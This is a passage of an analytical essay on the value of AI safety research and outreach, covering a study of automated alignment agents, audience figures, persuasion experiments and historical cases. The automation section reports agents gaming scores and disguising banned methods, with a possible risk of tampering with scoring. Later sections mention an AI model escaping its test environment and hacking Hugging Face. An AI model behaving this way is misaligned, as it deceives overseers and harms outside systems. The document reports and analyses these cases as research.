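The newcomers' contributions were also partly offset by the loss of useful work they might otherwise have done in their old fields. In AI safety this loss could be small, or the move could even be a further benefit, for instance if the newcomer would otherwise have been making AI systems more powerful. The five-year delay is a more serious difference. It is not long in medicine, but it could be too long if dangerous AI systems arrive within a decade.

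Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. Life scientists mostly work in small laboratories on narrow topics, whereas much AI safety research takes place inside a few companies or depends on access to their systems. The results also cover only the top 5% of scientists. Nobody is likely to stay out of a field for fear of challenging a median researcher, so losing one probably wouldn't attract many newcomers.

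### Safety research by AI systems

Salaries are another possible check on what one safety researcher is worth, but they give only a minimum estimate. In a study by Anthropic described below, outside safety researchers received $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At Jurkovic's $40 million per microdoom, a $300,000 salary is justified if the hire averts 0.0075 microdooms a year. Pay at this level is therefore consistent with almost any of the published estimates, so it can't be used to tell which one is right.

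The same study suggests that the value of some research skills is changing fast. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could fix ten known kinds of bad behaviour in other AI systems, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each problem, five agents running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a training method, and use it to train a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on several standard public tests, and the agent posted its findings for the other four to read. The agents weren't allowed to use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the small model's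 general abilities didn't count.

The agents found methods that improved scores on all ten problems. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the experimenters then carried out for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. No human idea improved the scores on three of the seven without damaging general abilities.

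An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours costs about $130, plus the cost of training the small models. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't see their scores and try again. The agents also scored roughly 150 methods per problem, while the humans offered about four ideas. Even if every attempt by either side had been drawn independently from the same range of quality, the agents would have had about an 82% chance of winning on all seven problems. So the result shows that rapid trial and error works, but not that an agent's typical idea is better than a human's.

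Another result in the study is harder to explain by the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores, which suggests the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to begin.

The agents can also work on models stronger than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its best attempt, out of more than 50, scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to improve its data, and the early version had already received some safety training.

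### Whether automation makes human work worth less or more

One reading is that human safety research is losing value. Under logarithmic returns, a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, which thousands of cheap automated researchers would greatly increase. They would also shorten the time until someone else made the same discovery. If a person finds a fix that a team of agents would have found a week later, then at the 5% rate used earlier, only about 0.1% of its protective value depends on that person.

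This applies most clearly to problems that already have good tests. The agents in Anthropic's study could improve their methods because people had already built the benchmarks. The agents also relied heavily on published research, mostly by humans. For the problem of giving in to users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods followed one existing approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on the same problem, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

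On the opposite reading, some human work becomes more valuable if people do it before automation arrives. Suppose a test for a newly discovered kind of failure leads to a fix only 10% of the time because few researchers are free to work on it. If teams of AI agents raise that to 90%, building the test becomes nine times as valuable. Discovering failures that nobody has yet measured would become more valuable for the same reason.

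In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect human judgement to stay important for longer. They argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then wrongly believe that their next system was safe. This could happen even if no automated researcher was trying to deceive anyone.

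Anthropic's agents sometimes broke the rules even on tasks with clear scores. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in some, an agent had tried to disguise a banned method. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported as its best. But Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents that did might tamper with the scoring or report only their best runs.

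They also expect progress to be slower on harder problems. A half-hour experiment is enough to test a fix for a simple unwanted behavior, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. Agents could then try far fewer ideas, and safety might improve more slowly than the systems' abilities, which are easier to measure.

Nobody knows how long people will keep an advantage in the work that the agents can't yet do. Chen and colleagues already propose automating parts of it with a program that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test, and a model that predicts which failures the next generation of AI systems will have. If these tools succeed within two or three years, a student who spends four years training to design such tests may finish too late to benefit from that advantage, while an experienced researcher could build the tests now.

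## What audience figures, surveys and persuasion experiments show about outreach

Someone who can't spend years training as a researcher can still talk to people who might. A podcast interview takes a guest perhaps five hours, including preparation, which is 1/16,000 of an 80,000-hour career. To do as much good as five more hours of safety work, the interview needs to produce only 1/16,000 of an extra safety career. That threshold is very low, and the main difficulty is finding out whether outreach meets it.

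### One podcast episode

80,000 Hours reports that it released 45 long interviews with experts on its podcast's main feed in 2024, and that people spent about 374,880 hours listening to or watching the show. That is about 8,300 hours per interview, equivalent to about 4,200 two-hour listens.

If one listen in 10,000 led to a career in AI safety that would not otherwise have happened, the interview would produce about 0.4 careers. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

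| Extra careers per listen (invented) | Careers per interview | Careers per year from the whole podcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 190 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 19 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 2 |

McAleese's counts imply that the field grew by about 230 people a year between 2022 and 2025. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a single podcast would account for 80% of that growth, which is hard to believe, especially because the show covered many other subjects in 2024.

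The organisation's job board offers another rough check on the estimate of 1 in 10,000 listens. People clicked on its vacancies 961,519 times in 2024, and 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found jobs or other placements through it that year, or about one for every 6,800 clicks. It thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. Someone who clicks on a vacancy is much closer to a new job than someone who listens to a podcast, but clicking takes little effort, and one applicant may click on dozens of vacancies. So the estimate is possible, but it isn't cautious.

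The 374,880 hours cover all the show's feeds and all its older episodes, so a typical 2024 interview got fewer than 8,300 hours that year. But people will also listen to it in later years, which the 2024 total leaves out. If the audience and the number of new interviews stayed constant, the two errors would cancel.

The 0.4 careers are also the effect of the whole episode, and the guest's own effect is smaller because the hosts would have interviewed somebody else if the guest had declined. If the replacement would have produced 95% as many careers, the guest adds only 0.02 careers, which avert 0.06 microdooms at three per career. That is still more than 300 times what is needed to justify the guest's five hours. The estimate is so favourable mainly because the guest spends only five hours, so it applies much less to the hosts and editors, who do this work full time.

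### Large audiences

Video can reach far more people than a podcast. In July 2025 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The film had 5.1 million views by the time of the organisation's 2025 review. It cost about $126,000 including staff time, or 2.5 cents a view. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 960,000 hours watching it, more than two and a half times the podcast's total for 2024. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, warned against using this film to predict how later videos would do, since the next would probably do less well.

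80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, which helped it reach hundreds of millions of people. Its newsletter list doubled from about 280,000 at the end of 2022 to 560,000 at the end of 2024. The campaign's results generally met or exceeded the organisation's expectations. But in 2025 its staff analysed who the advertisements had attracted and concluded that the advertisements weren't bringing in especially promising people cheaply enough. The organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

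The staff have a similar worry about the podcast. YouTube's share of its listening and viewing time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025, and they think the new viewers may be less engaged than the audience elsewhere. If so, careers per listen will fall as listens rise, and a forecast that holds the rate at 1 in 10,000 will be too high.

### Minutes per dollar

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare AI safety channels by what they achieve for their cost. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, used the formula

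quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three weights are judgements:

- Qa is the importance of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1, and most audiences fall between 1 and 10.
- Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message. An average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety, counts as 1.
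- Qm is how far the message agrees with the evaluator's own values, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for full agreement.

Abramovitch and Chen then divide the result by the cost, which includes the market value of any unpaid work, minus any revenue. Good channels scored about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they calculated that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube buys about 8 ordinary minutes. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10.

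These figures look almost too good when combined with the podcast estimate. If 10,000 two-hour listens produce one extra career, each extra career takes 1.2 million minutes of listening. At 150 to 300 minutes per dollar, that would cost only $4,000 to $8,000, and $4.8 million would pay for 600 to 1,200 extra careers, roughly the size of the whole field. Either a minute on these channels has much less effect than a minute of the podcast, or the estimate of one career per 10,000 listens is too high.

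Several creators disputed the data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes long interviews and short TikTok clips, said the estimate of his TikTok watch time was about ten times too low. He also put his costs at $8,000, while Abramovitch and Chen had put them at $24,000. His recalculation raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had left out weeks of unpaid work, and that the cost should be $26,000. Using that cost and a later count of his watch time, Trazzi got a score of 160.

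Miles objected too. Abramovitch and Chen had estimated that his videos cost $1 million and were watched for 32 million minutes. Miles could find only about $300,000 in grants, and he counted 46 million minutes in his channel's records. The estimate had also left out his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, which he estimated added 97 million minutes. He concluded that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up, which would account for part of the gap.

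The weights can change the ranking as much as the data. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1, while Trazzi gave them about 1. He pointed out that most of their watch time came from clips two to four minutes long, and that 61% of his viewers were over 35. Advertising rates are a less subjective measure of an audience's value. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, says advertisers pay roughly $3 to $10 per 1,000 views of a long YouTube video and 10 to 100 times less for short clips. These rates support a low weight per view for short clips, but a short clip also takes up much less of a viewer's time.

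Other readers doubted that impact is proportional to minutes watched. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the longer video gets 20% more minutes. Abramovitch was unsure about that comparison, but preferred the hour-long video if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. His answer implies that a minute of the long video is worth at least two thirds as much as a minute of the short one. The ranking of the channels depends heavily on whether minutes are the right measure. When the commenter Michael Dickens ranked them by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a factor of six.

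The comparison also covers only existing channels, so anyone thinking of starting a new one has to allow for projects that failed to find an audience. Suppose a successful channel gets 200 minutes per dollar, but nine out of ten attempts cost as much and get almost none. A new attempt then gets about 20 minutes per dollar on average.

### Watching and acting

Trazzi's main objection was that people can watch a video without acting on it. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025), he compared two videos that asked viewers to use a tool from the campaign group ControlAI to email their political representatives. One, from a small channel called Siliconversations, was almost entirely about that request. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. The other, from the much larger channel Rational Animations, had 1.4 million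 views but led to many fewer emails, which means fewer than one for every 700 views.

So the smaller audience took more action, at more than 17 times the rate per view. Trazzi proposed multiplying the number of views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. He acknowledged that this might be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. The emails are only a step towards a policy, and some people may have sent more than one.

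The comparison roughly shows how quickly response rates fall as the request gets harder. According to the video, sending an email takes 17 seconds, and about 1 view in 40 produced one. If 1 podcast listen in 10,000 leads to a career, the rate is 250 times lower for a commitment that takes up most of a working life. An organisation can count emails within a week, so it will be tempted to make videos that produce them, even if other videos would do more good in the long run.

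### How people say they entered the field

Another approach is to ask people who have already joined what brought them in. Most of the large surveys cover effective altruism or work on the long-term future, not AI safety alone.

In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 17.9% of respondents said they had first heard of it from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. In 2020, about 7% of respondents to the movement's survey named a podcast, compared with about 2% in a separate survey of people doing or considering work on the long-term future.

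Timing explains part of that gap. The longtermists had typically first encountered these ideas in 2015, two years before the 80,000 Hours Podcast began. Among people in the larger survey who had joined before 2017, only 3% named a podcast. Surveys of established people therefore mostly reflect the media of five or ten years earlier. Podcasts also vary widely in how many people they bring in. In 2024, half of the 136 people who had come through a podcast named Making Sense, by the writer Sam Harris.

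Podcasts do better on questions about influence than on questions about first contact. According to *Changes to the 80k podcast*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this work, asked people in 2023 what had led them to work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% named the podcast as an important part of that influence, more than named any of its other programmes. This fits how people use long interviews. Few people new to a subject choose to hear three hours about it, but someone already curious might listen to twenty episodes before applying for a job.

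All these answers depend on people recalling, often years later, something that seemed unimportant at the time. They probably remember a striking book more easily than a friend's passing remark. Many also came by more than one route. In the longtermist survey, the analyst gave about 15% of respondents more than one source, often because they couldn't say or didn't make clear which had come first. If a friend recommends a podcast and the podcast recommends a career adviser, one could reasonably credit all three with the same recruit.

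Selection bias is a bigger problem. Suppose a podcast introduced 5% of the field to AI safety, and those people are four times as likely as others to see a survey because the host mentions it. If everyone who sees the survey is equally likely to answer, 17% of respondents will name the podcast. The 2024 survey shows a milder version of this. When the analysts excluded respondents who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%.

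The bias can be much stronger in an organisation's survey of its own users. In a 2022 survey by 80,000 Hours, 61% of respondents named the organisation as the biggest influence on their careers among organisations and resources linked to effective altruism. But 80,000 Hours had advertised the survey three times in its newsletter and twice on its podcast, and had emailed people it had advised. In the same survey, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours. This figure is less flattering and harder to attribute to how respondents were recruited.

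Surveys of the AI safety field are smaller and have the same weakness. The organisation AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the organisers estimated from the timing of the replies that half had come from Miles's audience. Asking these respondents how they had discovered AI safety would have made his videos look very important. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Abramovitch met most of them at two social venues and acknowledged that this biased the sample towards San Francisco.

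Even a perfect sample of the field would leave out everybody who listened and did nothing. If 70 of the field's 1,100 people came through podcasts, the rate per listener would depend on whether 100,000 or 10 million people had heard the episodes. People in the field also can't say reliably what they would have done if the podcast hadn't existed. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is good evidence that the videos helped but weaker evidence that nothing else would have led them to the field.

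### Experiments on persuasion

An experiment can avoid both problems by showing a message to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who didn't see it. Political scientists have done this for decades, with discouraging results. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

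PoliSciData's summary of the paper gives two exceptions. Campaigns can persuade people when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding persuadable voters. They can also persuade people long before election day, and researchers can detect the effect if they measure it immediately, but it tends to fade.

Arguments about AI risk have more room to change minds than arguments in a general election, because most voters already know which party they prefer, whereas many people have hardly thought about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. But most experiments on AI risk measure opinions straight after the message, when election campaigns also look persuasive, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. A change of opinion that fades within a month is unlikely to lead someone into a career working on AI risk.

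Neuroscience News describes three online experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

Longer texts can also change opinions within one session. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American adults to read one of five sets of articles and asked for their views before and after. The 97 people who read explicit warnings about AI changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations, and describing AI systems in human terms made little difference to their views.

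Those readers had good reasons to pay attention, since each received $16.50 and the experimenters excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. People watching a video at home can close it after ten seconds. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about its own studies of chatbot persuasion. The most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and it is unclear how many people would choose to have them outside an experiment.

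Listeners may also hear counterarguments. According to an AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, the research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. When the arguments included counterarguments, people lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. Nothing in the summary indicates that anyone checked it against the original, so the figures are only a rough guide.

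A live event in March 2026 had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments for about 50. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

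| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, and one of its authors gave the talk. People who answer the same question before and after a talk can also guess which answer the speaker hopes for. Pressure to give that answer probably affected everyone to some extent, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the overall rise. Newcomers moved most but made up only about a sixth of the sample, and the experts' fall comes from just two people.

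People who believe a risk is real may still not feel moved to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people in which threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the message that worked with all of them began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then moved on to the recent case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only after that to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and involve no random assignment, and dial ratings don't show how people would vote.

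Few studies have followed up with people later. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, reported in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's study that 22% of people persistently changed their minds after seeing an article or video. Multiplying by circulation figures, the founder estimated that the group had persuaded 1.8 million people, but warned that the readership estimate might be too high. If one in 10,000 of those people had then taken up a safety career, that would be 180 people, about a quarter of the field's growth since 2022. Either people persuaded this way very rarely take up safety careers, or the group persuaded far fewer than 1.8 million.

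The best follow-up data on outreach come from interviews with AI researchers. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussing their objections. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment before, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

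Fifteen per cent is about 12 people, which seems like a lot for fewer than 100 hours of conversation. But the study had no comparison group, and "something new" could mean reading one paper. Oddly, none of those 12 had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect, but the researchers' prior views about AI risk didn't predict who would report one.

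### What an experiment on careers would require

These experiments measured opinions, reactions and, in Gates's case, people's own reports of what they had done. None recorded whether anyone later took a job in AI safety because of a message, or whether a government changed a policy. Several steps separate raising people's estimates of the risk from reducing the risk itself, and the experiments provide evidence only about the earliest one.

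Careers are hard to study this way because they change so rarely. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would join the field anyway, and that hearing an interview raises this to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, an experimenter would need

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

people in each group. That is 470,000 in total, nearly five times the podcast's subscribers at the end of 2024, and the experimenter would have to follow them for years.

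80,000 Hours could send a recommended interview to a random half of its newsletter list of about 560,000 people and compare the two halves' later job placements. The list is just large enough to detect a difference if everyone who was sent the interview listened to it, but most wouldn't. If only a tenth listened, the difference between the halves would shrink to a tenth, and the experiment would need more than 16 million people in each half.

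A more practical experiment would measure a more common step that usually comes before a career change, such as applying for career advice or a training programme. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024. If 1% of a group would normally apply and the message raised this to 1.2%, about 43,000 people in each half of the experiment would be enough to detect the increase. The experiment still wouldn't show how many of the extra applicants eventually do useful work, and they may be less committed than those who would have applied anyway.

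### Why one episode rarely decides anything

People usually come across an argument several times before they act on it. Trazzi describes hearing an interview about *AI 2027*, reading the full scenario, watching two videos about it and then editing clips from further interviews. He understood more each time. If he had missed one of the videos, he would probably have reached nearly the same views slightly later.

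An episode adds less when the listener would meet these other sources anyway. Suppose each of ten podcasts, videos and articles has a 20% chance of persuading a certain listener, independently of the rest. An episode adds 20 percentage points to the chance of persuasion if the listener would otherwise meet none of them, but only 2.7 points (20% × 0.8⁹) if the listener will meet the other nine. The other nine are not fully independent in practice, since Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels.

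Much of the audience also agrees already. At the Harvard talk, 93% of those surveyed thought beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the talk raised that share by three points. After 80,000 Hours' podcast turned mostly to AI, several listeners told its team that they found it repetitive, and some who used to recommend it to friends had stopped. One worried that the show reached only people who were already convinced, since nobody else would choose to listen.

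A member of the team agreed that the show had become too narrow, but gave two reasons why familiar material can still be useful. First, YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the show, and they may be persuaded by an interview that subscribers find boring. Second, people who are already convinced may need detailed information before they can do anything useful. For example, an official who accepts that AI is dangerous still has to decide which rules to support, and an episode on that subject could help.

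The guest can affect this overlap by choosing where to appear. If a show's regular listeners have heard the same case from five other people, a sixth will add little. The same guest might do more on a programme about farming or law, where listeners have fewer other sources, even if the audience is a tenth of the size. In the calculation above, reaching one listener with no other source does more than reaching seven who will also hear from all nine other sources.

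### Small and powerful audiences

An episode is most likely to be decisive if one of its listeners is about to make an important decision. Abramovitch and Chen suggested that an audience of only the American president might have a weight as high as 1 billion in their formula. A typical podcast interview gets about 500,000 minutes of attention. If its other listeners have a weight of 4, then a 1 in 60,000 chance that the president hears all two hours is worth as much as the rest of the audience.

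This mostly follows from the weight, which nobody has measured. But it explains why Chen wanted to include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, even though few of his interviews are about AI safety. Patel's known admirers include heads of state and of very large companies. Trading firms make a similar judgement when they advertise on technical channels with modest audiences, because a few viewers might become traders.

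A powerful listener affects the risk only through a chain of steps, so estimating the probability of each step is a better guide than using a single weight. The inputs here are all invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an official who is about to decide on an AI rule hears the interview, a 5% chance that hearing it changes the official's view of the rule, and a 10% chance that the new view changes the final decision. The chance that the interview changes the decision is then 1 in 10,000. If the rule would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the interview averts one microdoom by this route, about as much as the 0.4 careers would at three microdooms each. If the rule would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point, the interview averts 0.1 microdooms.

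Officials also have sources other than podcasts. A president, for example, will probably hear the main arguments from advisers, briefings or lobbyists. A podcast interview matters most if the official trusts the guest more than those sources, or if it supplies a fact that nobody else has mentioned before the decision. A private briefing for ten legislative staff the week before a vote could therefore be worth more than a video with a million views, if the vote is close and the staff don't already know what the briefing covers. The briefing could also do more harm than the video if its advice is wrong.

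## Cases where one person seemed to matter, and the risk of doing harm

In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up that is now Google's main AI laboratory, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Eliezer Yudkowsky hosted the conference with Thiel's money, and the meeting led Thiel to back DeepMind. The meeting is a plausible example of a conversation about AI that changed history.

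### DeepMind and OpenAI

According to Business Insider, DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis told the New York Times that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he explained that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to see him and his cofounders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million.

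Hassabis's meeting with Thiel depended less on luck than a chance meeting would have. Without the conference, Hassabis would still have wanted Thiel's money and would probably have looked for another introduction. Thiel was harder to replace than the conference. LittleSis also lists Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Scott Banister and Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners, so other investors were willing to fund it at some point. But Tallinn's fund skipped the first round and joined in the second and third, and an investor who followed Thiel might not have invested in his place.

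AI research would have continued without DeepMind. The 2012 image-recognition result that persuaded large technology companies to take neural networks seriously came from a group at the University of Toronto. Suppose there was a 10% chance that DeepMind would have failed without the party, and that its failure would have delayed the whole field by a year (both numbers are invented). With those numbers, the party would have brought advanced AI forward by about five weeks in expectation, although it most likely made no difference.

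OpenAI's origins are connected to the same people. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes Yudkowsky's influence on Thiel and on one of DeepMind's cofounders, and Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress. Altman's own statements support some of this. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later came out in court, he wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

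Altman was also needling a critic, so he may have exaggerated in the tweet. The email gives a motive that didn't depend on Yudkowsky, since a rich founder who disliked Google's lead had enough reason to start a competitor. But if the tweet is even partly right, Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career warning about AI, helped start two of the companies he warns about.

### A scenario, a letter and an essay

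The public interventions of 2025 and 2026 are better documented. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes how AI systems might automate AI research and become far more capable than people. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. They wrote that they aimed for accuracy and weren't recommending anything, though they hoped to start a broad conversation.

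The following month, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) interviewed the American vice president partly about AI. Vance mentioned having read a paper by one of Douthat's recent guests, though he didn't name the scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo had just been on the show. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI won't destroy the world soon"), which relays a Guardian article, reports that Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing an AI arms race with China. A reader in his position could conclude from the scenario either that America should slow down or that it has to win the race.

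Kokotajlo's own contribution is hard to isolate. *AI 2027* had five authors, including Scott Alexander, who already had a large blog audience and recalls doing a lot of the writing (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, so the idea wasn't new. Kokotajlo's history was much rarer. He had worked on forecasts at OpenAI and resigned partly so that he could speak freely. When he appeared before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, he could speak as both a former insider and a co-author of a well-known scenario (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

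In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later.

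One ordinary signature out of 1,134 adds almost nothing to what a government learns from the letter. Early and prominent signatures probably mattered more, because colleagues could see from them that signing was safe. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing: he wanted to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. The signers also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

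Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count of signers as a share of each company's staff, based on LinkedIn profiles:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI every week, attributes much of the letter's support to its wording. People who would have refused to call for a pause could sign a request for the option to slow down later. If he is right, whoever drafted that request contributed far more than a typical signer.

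The drafters also had good timing. OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Altman and Hassabis had recently called for an international watchdog. Anthropic had argued in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The letter expressed views already common inside the companies and would probably have had much less support a year earlier.

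In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities now. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He proposed that outside evaluators get lasting, "employee-like" access to each company, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

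Altman agreed publicly and pledged to match that step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". The essay may therefore have turned an internal discussion into a public promise sooner, rather than changing OpenAI's policy on its own.

OpenAI's eventual plan was narrower than the promise. In November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would examine its systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that the groups' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal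 messages. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thought it clearly fell short of Altman's pledge.

The pledge may not even be the reason the programme exists. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between AI companies and the American government that came after the essay. OpenAI had also worked with outside evaluators for years. Estimating what Amodei added would require knowing how likely the accord was without the essay, and how much access the evaluators would have got without his example.

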